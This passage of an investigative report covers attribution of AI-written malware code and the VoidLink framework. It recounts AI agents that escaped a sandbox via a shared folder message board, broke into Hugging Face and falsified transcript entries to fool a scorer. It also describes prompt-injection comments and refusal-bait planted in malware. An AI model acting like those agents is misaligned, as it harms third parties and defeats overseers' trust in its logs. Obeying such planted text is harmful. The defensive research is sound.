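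*h*<sub>spec</sub> = *h*<sub>base</sub> − *h*<sub>com</sub>

Training minimizes *L*<sub>cls</sub> + 0.2 *L*<sub>rc</sub>, where *L*<sub>cls</sub> grows when the classifier names the wrong model and *L*<sub>rc</sub> grows when two solutions to the same problem get different values of *h*<sub>com</sub>. The separation worked in the sense that using *h*<sub>com</sub> alone to identify which of four models wrote a Java program was no better than guessing (24.89% accuracy). But the subtraction raised the classifier's score only slightly, from 92.65% to 93.17%.

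On problems it had not seen, the classifier's average F1 score was 98.38 with comments and 92.94 when the models had to leave them out. (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and a perfect score is 100.) Comments mattered most when the classifier was tested on a new programming language. After training on C, Go and Java, it correctly identified the model behind 69.7% of uncommented Python programs and 93.5% of commented ones. Comments are ordinary prose in any programming language, and *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites several studies that identified models from their prose.

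### Automatic changes to the code

Tihanyi and colleagues used standard tools to alter every JavaScript program in their collection. A *minifier* removes comments, spaces and line breaks, and web developers routinely use one to make pages load faster. *Name mangling* replaces descriptive names with very short ones. *Code obfuscation* makes a program hard to read without changing what it does, and a deobfuscator partly reverses this.

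In their introduction, Tihanyi and colleagues report accuracies of 91% for minified code, 93% for name-mangled code and 85% for deobfuscated code, without specifying the number of candidate models. Their detailed results are somewhat different:

| Version of the code | Five OpenAI models | Ten models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 93.6% | 86.0% |
| Name-mangled | 90.0% | 89.7% | 83.6% |
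| Deobfuscated | 89.9% | 89.8% | 79.9% |
| Guessing | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The researchers left minified code out of these results because it scored almost the same as mangled code. They report that accuracy fell on obfuscated code but give no figure. They attribute the fall to obfuscated programs being longer in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. Their main classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, so it covers a smaller share of a longer program. The fall may therefore come partly from this limit rather than from a loss of style.

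A program's structure survives alteration better than its comments because the program can't work without it. A minifier can delete every comment and shorten every local name without changing what the program does. After minification, the photo backup script would still create a folder, go through the files, skip those with a backup, count the copies and return the total, whereas the terse version of the script never counts anything. Programmers call the path that values such as the count take through a program its *data flow*, and a minifier leaves it mostly unchanged.

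Tihanyi and colleagues also compared programs by GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini, both within each model and between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of data flow averaged 0.40 for programs by the same model and 0.19 for programs by different models. Short sequences of symbols separated the models almost as well (0.25 and 0.04), but they change when a tool renames the variables.

The researchers conclude that their classifiers rely on the code's structure once its surface features have been removed. This is plausible, but they did not test which features the classifiers used. Mangling normally preserves error messages, other quoted text and the names of library functions. The wording of an error message could identify a model much as a comment could.

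Results for newer models are more mixed. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, collected short Python solutions from models including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They removed the docstrings, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds), gave all local variables standard names and reformatted the code. The altered programs still passed the same tests. Their trained classifier picked which of two solutions came from a given model, so guessing would score 50%. On the original code, it was right 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. On the altered code, it was right 93% to 96% of the time when one of the models was GPT-5, but only 58% to 83% for other pairs.

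For some pairs of models, 26% to 33% of the altered solutions were identical character for character, so no method could tell those solutions apart. But the original solutions were short, averaging 7 to 20 lines for the five main models, and longer programs leave more room for individual choices.

### Deliberate rewriting

A person or model rewriting a program can change its structure as well as its surface. The most detailed evidence on attribution after such changes concerns human authors. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, fine-tuned seven language models to recognize 463 programmers from about 12,000 pieces of code. They tested robustness on solutions by 198 people from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They had GPT-4o alter each solution in 28 ways, one at a time, and submitted the results to the website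 to check that they still worked.

Rewriting often broke the code. The website accepted only 42% of the 114,016 altered solutions, and the researchers kept 35,498 after further checks. Code Llama, which the researchers could only partly fine-tune, misclassified 56.6% of these. An older method that doesn't start from a pretrained language model misclassified 42.2%, and the six fully fine-tuned models misclassified between 15.7% and 28.7%.

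DeepSeek-Coder was the most accurate classifier on unaltered code, at 74% on the LeetCode solutions, but the most fragile of the six classifiers when the code was altered. Dipongkor and colleagues found that the fragile classifiers relied heavily on a few kinds of feature, so one change could remove most of what they used. The sturdier ones used many kinds, so a single change left most of those features intact. Two of the sturdiest were also trained on altered copies of the same programs before fine-tuning, which suggests that defenders should include altered code in their training data.

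These percentages don't apply directly to AI authors. A classifier that identifies AI models chooses among fewer candidates and can train on thousands of programs from each, which should make it harder to mislead. But a real attacker could make many changes at once, and knowing how the classifier works also helps. In one comparison, an attack that used the inner workings of a classifier's underlying model succeeded 67% to 80% of the time, while GPT-4o's rewrites succeeded 18% to 25% of the time. Bisztray and colleagues did not test deliberate disguise, but they cite earlier work in which edits misled two classifiers of human authors in 99% of attempts.

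Short scripts are hard to attribute even when unaltered. DeepSeek-Coder correctly attributed 50% of human-written solutions with up to 50 tokens and 82% of those with 501 to 1,000. Dipongkor and colleagues recommend at least 200 tokens for reliable attribution.

A model that rewrites existing code may also leave its own style in it. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) tested this on programs that a human had written and a model had then completed or rewritten. The best classifier labeled 58% of them as entirely AI-written. Many of these mistakes involved Python files that Fujii and colleagues had used a Llama model to rewrite as training data. If an attacker had one model rewrite another's code, a classifier might similarly attribute the code to the second model, but the benchmark did not test this.

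### New versions and fine-tuned models

Developers replace their models every few months, so a classifier soon has to classify code from versions that weren't in its training data. *AICD Bench* contains the closest test of this on code. It has two million samples in nine programming languages, from 77 models in 11 families such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini. The classifier has to name the model family or label the code as human-written. Some test samples come from models in the training data, and others come from different models in the same families.

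Orel and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages F1 scores across classes so that a rare family counts as much as a common one. On a scale from 0 to 1, their classifiers averaged 0.149 for familiar models and 0.046 for unfamiliar ones. Random guessing scored 0.057 on the test as a whole. The averages include several simple classifiers that failed on almost everything, but the best classifier reached only 0.328 overall.

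This is far below the results for C and JavaScript, but the tests differ. In the C and JavaScript studies, every model answered the same prompts in one language and contributed the same number of programs. The benchmark mixes languages, prompts and kinds of code, with much more from some sources than others. Orel and colleagues also trained their classifiers mainly to check that the benchmark worked, so a more careful effort could probably do better.

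The best classifier recognized 80.7% of the programs written by OpenAI's models, but that class contained only GPT-4o and its smaller version. It recognized just 7.0% of DeepSeek's programs. It assigned more than half of Gemini's programs to Gemma, a separate family that Google also develops, so an investigator would still have identified the right company.

A public competition in 2026 set a similar problem. One entry, *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), describes the task as assigning code to one of ten model families or to human authors, including code from unfamiliar members of those families. Another entry, *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), warns that high overall accuracy hid an almost complete failure on the rarer families. A classifier can score well overall by handling only the common classes well.

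Two models from the same family can also have opposite habits. Barkhordar and Thapa found a docstring in 98% of Claude Haiku 4.5's solutions, but in only 7 of the 257 by Claude Opus 4.6. When they asked GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, to pick out Opus's solution from a pair by Opus and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it was right only 7.8% of the time, because it usually attributed the solution with a docstring to Claude. Choosing the solution without a docstring would have been right 98.4% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex could evidently tell the two styles apart, but it matched them to the wrong names. An investigator who asks a chatbot to name the author could be misled in the same way.

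Fine-tuning is a related problem, because anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. There appear to be no published tests of whether a classifier trained on a model's code still recognizes that model after someone else has fine-tuned it. Some families in *AICD Bench* include models that their developers trained further on code, but the averages do not isolate the effect of that training.

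Some evidence on how fine-tuning affects attribution comes from image generators. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) measures how far the statistical traces in a model's images move during fine-tuning. After 4,000 training steps on photographs, the image model SDXL had moved 6.82 units from its original version, slightly more than the 6.76 units between the original SDXL and SD1.5, a separate base model. In three of four runs with a lighter form of fine-tuning, the images still matched the right base model. Among five heavily restyled models, only 1 of 360 sets of images did, although every set from a descendant of SD1 or SD2 matched one of those two generations. Code may behave differently because, unlike an image, it has to run. Even so, a fine-tuned model may not keep its parent's coding style.

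### When the right model is not on the list

The C and JavaScript classifiers always choose one of the models they trained on. If the true author is any other model, the answer is certain to be wrong. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on the models on its list, and 30% of the samples come from models outside it. At best, it is right about 95% of the remaining 70%:

0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, or 66.5%

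If half the samples came from outside, the limit would be 47.5%.

The classifier's stated confidence doesn't solve this. It computes a score *z* for each of the *K* models on its list and converts the scores to probabilities with the formula

*p*<sub>k</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*z*<sub>K</sub>)).

These probabilities add up to 1 across the listed models, so a model that is not on the list gets none. Code from an unlisted model can therefore be attributed to model A with high probability if the two models write in similar styles.

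The risk that an attribution to a particular model is wrong depends on which listed models the programs from unlisted models are attributed to. Suppose there are 1,000 programs, 140 from each of five listed models and 300 from others, and that the errors on listed models are spread evenly.

| | Unfamiliar programs spread evenly | Unfamiliar programs all resemble A |
|---|---|---|
| Programs labeled A | 200 | 440 |
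| Share of these that A wrote | 66.5% | 30% |
| Programs labeled B | 200 | 140 |
| Share of these that B wrote | 66.5% | 95% |

In the right-hand column, "B" is a reliable answer and "A" is usually wrong, but the investigator cannot tell this from the classifier's test results.

A better classifier could label a program "none of these". Suppose it gave that label to 80% of the unfamiliar programs, but also to 20% of the familiar ones. It would then name a model for 620 of the 1,000 programs, and about 86% of those names would be correct. The other 380 programs would have no model named, including 140 written by models on its list. Both Bisztray and colleagues and Tihanyi and colleagues leave unfamiliar models to future work, so it is not known how well such a classifier would do on real code.

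The share of outside models in real investigations is also unknown, but 30% may well be too low. The models in the C study were current in mid-2025. Barkhordar and Thapa had to drop planned tests because two models they had used in March 2026 were no longer available through the same service that September. Malware also differs from the programs in these studies, which were mostly exercises that a single model completed from one prompt. TuxBot, for instance, combined model-written files with older botnet code, so a classifier that attributed the whole project to one source would have been wrong.

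### What an investigator can do with a model's name

Guo and colleagues list incident investigation among the uses of model attribution. Identifying the model is most useful when it leads investigators to a company with records. A company that runs a model on its own servers may keep prompts, answers and account details for some time, and an investigator with legal authority can request them. The company could search these records for an unusual function name or error message from the malware. A match could provide an account, a date and the attacker's instructions, which are much stronger evidence than the style of the code.

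The classifier does not have to be very accurate for this purpose. If it ranks three companies as the most likely sources, the investigator can approach all three, and a wrong guess leads only to one fruitless request. A public accusation would need much stronger evidence.

Attackers can run open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 on their own computers, which leaves no provider records to request. They may also reach a model through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which the C and JavaScript studies used. The developer's records might then lead only to the intermediary. In these cases, leftover text can be more informative than style. For instance, the DeepSeek citation markers that Arctic Wolf found suggest that the attacker used the online service rather than a downloaded copy.

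Identifying the model that wrote an attacker's code does very little to identify the attacker, because so many people use the same models. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular group carried out an attack, and knows that this group always uses model A. If a third of all other attackers also use A, then even being certain that A wrote the code raises the chance only to about 3%. An uncertain identification raises it less. Tihanyi and colleagues also warn that people might deliberately imitate a model's style, so a group that knew its rival's favorite model could use the same one to cast suspicion on that rival.

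## Reconstructing an operation from plans, notes and logs

Knowing which model wrote an attacker's code leaves most of an investigator's questions open. It does not show how the attacker planned the work, how long it took, how many people took part or which decisions they left to the model. AI-assisted projects often leave other artifacts that bear on these questions, including plans, progress reports, messages between agents and logs. Turning them into an account of what happened takes five steps:

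1. Copy the files, with their dates and folder structure, before anyone can delete or change them.
2. Put the files and events in order of time.
3. Match the plans to the code, to see whether the code follows the plans' rules and order of work.
4. Infer who decided what, for example by separating a person's instructions from a model's additions.
5. Test the account against records that the attacker did not write, such as the date on which an outside service received a file.

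Outside records are especially important for AI-assisted work because a model can write a detailed plan for a large team in minutes, even if no such team exists.

### VoidLink

VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers. An attacker who has broken into a server can use it to hide there, steal access keys and load any of more than 30 additional tools. The security company Check Point began studying it in early December 2025, after someone submitted a compiled copy to VirusTotal. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), the code was so well engineered that the analysts first thought a team had spent months on it.

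The developer then accidentally exposed the project in an open directory on a server, where anyone on the internet could list and download the files. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the analysts recovered source code, design documents, test reports and schedules. The earliest plan, in Chinese and dated November 27, 2025, divided 20 weeks of work among three teams, each with its own programming language. The project's documents eventually described about 30 weeks of engineering.

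The three teams described in the plans apparently never existed. The plans had seemed to confirm the analysts' first impression, since only a well-funded organization would need three teams and such a schedule. But the analysts had also seen new versions of the malware gain features much faster than the schedule allowed. They looked at the documents again and concluded from the uniform formatting and exceptional detail that a model had written them.

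The same documents also recorded how the developer had worked with the model. They included a rulebook for the code, which covered details like the header at the top of each file. The recovered source code followed the rulebook so closely that Check Point has little doubt the model wrote the code to those instructions. According to a test report dated December 4, the working program had more than 88,000 lines. If the project began on November 27, that is an average of over 12,000 lines a day.

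The directory also contained helper files from TRAE, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. TRAE automatically creates these files, which preserve parts of what the user told the agent. The developer had apparently copied them to the server along with the code. The files show that the developer gave the agent a text file about the design of a control server, probably along with a small existing codebase, and asked for an architecture summary, a review of legal risks and a technical roadmap. The developer also told the agent not to write code yet or give details of attack techniques. Check Point suspects this was a way around the model's safety training, but says it may just have been an efficient way to start.

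These files are the best evidence of who decided what, but Check Point doesn't have the full conversation. It writes that the developer asked for a plan with several teams, yet the instructions it summarizes don't mention teams. The model may have come up with the idea of using teams.

The evidence for the one-week timeline is uneven. The VirusTotal submission shows when a working version existed, and the developer could not have altered that date. The starting date and the line count come only from the developer's files. Some of the code may be older than the plan, although Check Point believes the original codebase was minimal and that the model rewrote all of it.

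The evidence that one person did the work is weaker. The speed shows that the work didn't need a large team, but two or three people with the same tools could have worked just as fast. Check Point's January report described a single developer as "likely", and its later digest left out the word.

Check Point's analysts also tried to reproduce the work by giving the recovered specifications to the ordinary version of TRAE and having a model build the framework one sprint (a short block of planned work) at a time. The resulting code resembled the real source in structure and content, though Check Point does not measure how closely. This shows that the documents were detailed enough for a model to build the framework from them, with a person only testing the results and refining the plans. The evidence that the plans came before the code is the dates on the files. The reproduction can't establish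 that order, because specifications written from finished code would also lead a model to similar code.

The analysts also noticed that the choice of model still affected the code's style, but that the detailed rules left the model less room for interpretation. Code written to such rules would probably be harder to attribute to a particular model. The documents do not identify the developer. Smadja of Check Point told CTech that the developer probably has ties to China, which fits the language of the plans but still leaves a very large number of suspects.

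### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved this way.

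OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them offline and apart from one another. They could all fetch software from Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders there that other agents could see. It used a folder name to ask for help:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

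Other agents replied in the same way, using the folder names as a message board. On July 10, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on July 16, the company still did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and found Hugging Face credentials while investigating. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that both companies were investigating the same incident.

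*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behavior. Two of the researchers are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one is from Redwood Research. They worked for six days at OpenAI's offices with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and raw chains of thought. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

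### Dating the actions and finding the gaps

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to work these out. They looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example after running a command that prints the date, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw the clock at times *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, with the second reading *n* steps after the first, the estimated time of step *k* is

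*t*<sub>1</sub> + (*k*/*n*)(*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>).

If an agent saw the time 10:00 and then 10:20 forty steps later, the method would place its tenth step at about 10:05. The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbors. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

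To estimate how much they were missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more. They conclude that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages, though one miss in 100 is also consistent with a true figure of about 95%. Many transcripts had gaps, so the collection covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

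This check had already led OpenAI to give the investigators more transcripts. On their second visit, they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected with search terms related to the intrusion. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample of messages about the attack and estimated that this set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the message board and provided the resulting transcripts, about 1,200 in all, including some from the earlier set.

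The larger collection also showed that "PHASEONE", a word used in the messages, was an agent named after the program it was supposed to attack. The investigators had assumed it meant a stage of a joint project, a natural assumption about a group that talked of plans and teams. In both cases, analysts at first mistakenly read an organization into the text.

### Findings that depended on readable text

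Hugging Face had to infer the attackers' motive mostly from their actions, about 17,600 of which are covered in its later timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that the agent was trying to steal the test solutions instead of solving the task. The inference was reasonable because the only customer content the attackers accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who worked on the timeline, also concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

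Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, reached a different conclusion about the main motive. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They hoped that files on Hugging Face would help them fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how a flag had been obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag they had calculated.

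A record of commands shows an agent downloading a private dataset, but the command is the same whether the agent is looking for solutions or for information about the scorer. Hugging Face's logs contained no separate trace of the mistaken belief about the scorer.

The two accounts still differ in emphasis. The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not inspect the labels closely and note that the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI also reviewed the agents' reasoning, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) names looking up solutions online as a primary driver. A model's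 written reasoning may also omit what drove its behavior.

OpenAI supports one part of the explanation with evidence that doesn't depend on what agents wrote about their motives. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model in tests before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This suggests that agents turned to the board because they were stuck.

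Coordination left more traces in the logs. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), which it could identify without reading any messages between agents. The actions Hugging Face recorded peaked on July 11, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and so did the traffic on OpenAI's message board. The two companies' separate records therefore agree on when the attack peaked. But the summary of Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent", as if there had been only one.

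The messages show how the agents divided the work. One agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that received its assignments passed some of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent. Agents near the end of their allotted effort volunteered, some only under pressure, for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others information.

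Text can also preserve a decision not to act. One agent had found a way to send email from a computer the agents had broken into, and it asked the board for consent to write to a dataset's owner and request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access. The first agent dropped the idea, so a log of emails would not have recorded the episode.

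The table lists the simplest kind of record that would have been enough for each finding.

| Finding | Simplest sufficient record |
|---|---|
| How the agents got into Hugging Face's servers | Commands and server logs |
| About 700 agents took part | OpenAI's logs of each agent's commands |
| One agent assigned work to many others | Text of messages |
| An agent vetoed the email | Text of messages |
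| Most agents wanted information about the scorer | Private reasoning, with some support from messages |
| Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task | Private reasoning |
| Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did | Private reasoning |

The agents posted messages by creating folders, so a complete log of their commands would include the messages. Investigators could read them only because the agents wrote in something close to English, which they did for each other's benefit and without being told to be readable to humans. The first message is still obscure without its author's transcript, where the agent explains that "no consumer" meant that no other part of the program used the flaw's output.

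### False entries in the transcripts

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, agents deliberately falsified entries so that the recorded command or its result differed from what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, easily spotted tests by agents preparing to deceive the automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The investigators saw only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide anything from people.

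An earlier search for deception had missed these entries, and the investigators found them only on their third visit. The later search also missed at least one known case, so the true share is probably higher than 7%. The investigators cannot rule out more skillful falsification, but they argue that agents would probably have gone through intermediate stages first, and the investigators saw none.

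In this case the log contained false entries and the model's reasoning helped expose them, although overseers might expect a log of actions to be more reliable than a model's own words. In the examples Wijk and colleagues describe, the agent comments privately on the success of its test. A search for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning found no examples. The investigators suggest that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about their reasoning being scored, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. Records can also be wrong without tampering, as TuxBot's password file was.

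The message board may not be intact. Agents tried to edit or delete messages. The investigators never saw an attempt succeed, but OpenAI made its copy of the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran Artifactory. The copy also had no messages from before July 6. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company took an earlier, compromised Artifactory offline on July 5 and preserved its storage. The replacement started empty, and Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from the earlier period.

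### More text than people can read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for all 1,300, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. There were also 1.2 million entries on the message board, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share.

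The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. The agents searched the transcripts, labeled behavior and selected passages for people to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators again had more text than they could check.

The analysis agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarized this did not make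 clear that the description was deceptive. An overseer who read only the summary would have thought the behavior less serious than it was.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it presented a misleading picture of agents like itself, though they noticed no specific lies. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. Using a different company's model might have reduced the risk of bias toward similar agents, but would not have prevented ordinary mistakes.

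Hugging Face used AI for the same reason. Its analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work it estimates would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model before an attack.

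### Who gets to see the records

Check Point could read VoidLink's plans because the developer left a folder open. It calls this a "rare glimpse" and asks how many other sophisticated frameworks were built with AI but left no such evidence. It also reports in its digest that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces in open forums. If developers protect their files, investigators can't read the plans, however clearly the model wrote them.

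Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could read the agents' reasoning because OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI asked for the analysis and limited the dates it covered, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The analysis did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase many others. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also disclose that, when making judgment calls in drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

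The investigators had repeated access, although OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. If the investigation had ended after that visit, the report would have been based on a small part of the relevant activity and missed the falsified entries. Readers outside the company still have to trust the investigators' paraphrases and OpenAI's selection. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the company's technical report for containing almost no verbatim reasoning, although the accompanying blog post quotes several passages.

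While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base. It reconstructed the agents' actions from those logs and checked them against its own logs. This gave it a detailed account of the break-in, but it learned whose agents they were only after OpenAI got in touch.

Many investigators have only the malware. SecurityBuzz (2026) reports on an analysis of VoidLink in which the security company Ontinue worked from the compiled program. Ontinue's researchers found numbered "Phase" labels in the startup code, with phase 7 missing and phase 5 assigned to two different functions. They took this as a sign that someone had joined code from several sessions with a model. Labels like these can suggest that a model helped, but investigators cannot tell from them how many people worked on VoidLink or how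 long it took.

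## Checking whether comments, plans and records are true

VoidLink's plans were easy to read, but they described three teams that apparently never existed. Readable text can be false because its author made a mistake, because a model invented it or wrote a plausible explanation after the fact, or because someone planted it to deceive. The reason affects where a reader should look for the truth.

### Four kinds of false text

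An honest error often starts as an accurate comment. This invented function calculates shipping costs for an online shop:

```python
def shipping_cost(order_total):
    """Return the shipping cost. Orders of $50 or more ship free."""
    if order_total >= 35:
        return 0
    return 4.99
```

The docstring no longer matches the code, and no error message will reveal this. A reader can see that the two conflict, but not which one is right. The shop may have lowered its threshold, or a programmer may have typed the wrong number. The project's change history or the shop's published terms would probably show which is correct.

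The change history is less help with invented text, which was never true. Examples from real attacks include `import mimikatz`, which names a nonexistent library, and a severity score for an unpublished flaw. A reader has to check these details against an outside source, such as the public list of Python libraries.

An explanation written after the fact can describe the code accurately and still give the wrong reason for it. An agent might insert a fixed number to pass a test, then describe it in a comment as a sensible default. *Faithfulness* is how far a written explanation reflects what produced the behavior. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested how a hint affects the role of a model's reasoning. They asked a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for its verdict on 100 stories whose author most readers had judged to be in the wrong. The model said the author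 was not in the wrong 95% of the time when given a hint saying so, compared with 37% without the hint.

They then measured whether any step in the written reasoning had changed the likely verdict. Without the hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one such step. With the hint, only 15% did, although the model still wrote out its reasoning. The hint had apparently settled most verdicts in advance, so the model's reasons, even if good, probably didn't decide them.

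Some false text is planted deliberately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified entries in their own transcripts to prepare for an automated scorer, and malware authors have also begun to write comments for automated readers.

### Comments aimed at AI analysts

Some security tools give a language model the text of a suspicious file and ask what the file does. The model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, and it may follow a sentence in the file as if the analyst had written it. Placing instructions in text that a model will read is called *prompt injection*. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early malware sample that tried this, apparently a prototype. The injected text failed against some models, and Check Point could only guess why the malware's author had included it.

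By October 2026, Cisco's security research team Talos had confirmed 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the technique to FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI tools that they need not analyze the file because it only generates prime numbers, but the script contains no code that does so. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts by at least four actors.

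The copying shows that attackers think the comment is worth including, but they need little reason to include it because adding it takes no effort. In Talos's tests, the most successful techniques steered the result in the attacker's favor in about 35% of runs. Nobody knows how often they work in real attacks.

*GuardBreaker*, by the security company ESET, describes a different approach, in which the attacker tries to make the model refuse to read the file. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, attacked a target in Ukraine using a script with a comment that contained a fake request for help building a nuclear weapon. The script was written to download MATCHBOIL, a program that installs further malware. ESET believes the group wanted the request to trigger the model's safety training before the model reached the malicious code.

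There is good evidence that the comment was meant to defeat AI analysis, since it has no effect when the script runs and the same group's recent malware also checked whether analysis tools such as Wireshark were running. But BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reports have not named any model or product that the comment defeated. Such a comment could plausibly work, though, since commercial models refused to help Hugging Face with its attack logs even though nobody had planted anything in them.

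ESET also mentions a software package whose main file repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before the model reached the malicious code further down.

### How easily false text misleads a model

Tests of false comments give mixed results. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and gave them to eight models with different sets of comments. Some comments falsely stated that a security team had already approved the code. Without comments, the commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws and the open-source models 53% to 72%. The false comments changed these rates by −5 to +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A sample of 100 programs is too small to rule out a small effect, and Thornton didn't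 test attackers who revise their comments after seeing what works.

Text around the code had a larger effect in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave eight models identical code and varied the accompanying text. They described the author as a leading security engineer or a new junior developer, reported that an earlier scan had found the code safe or vulnerable, and worded the task in a reassuring or alarming way. Between the reassuring and alarming versions, the models' verdicts shifted by an average of 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier scan and 18.4% for the author's reputation. Alarming text made the models flag more of both the safe and the vulnerable code, and they often switched to "vulnerable" without finding the actual flaw.

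The two studies are compatible. Thornton's models could check a false comment against the nearby code, but a model can't tell from the code whether its author is a senior engineer. Thornton also cites *CodeCrash*, in which misleading comments and names lowered models' scores on code-reasoning tasks by an average of 23.2%. Finding a familiar type of flaw may depend less on comments and names than those tasks do. Defenders can't control an attacker's comments, but they can word the task neutrally and withhold the author's name and any earlier verdict.

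### Reading a hostile file

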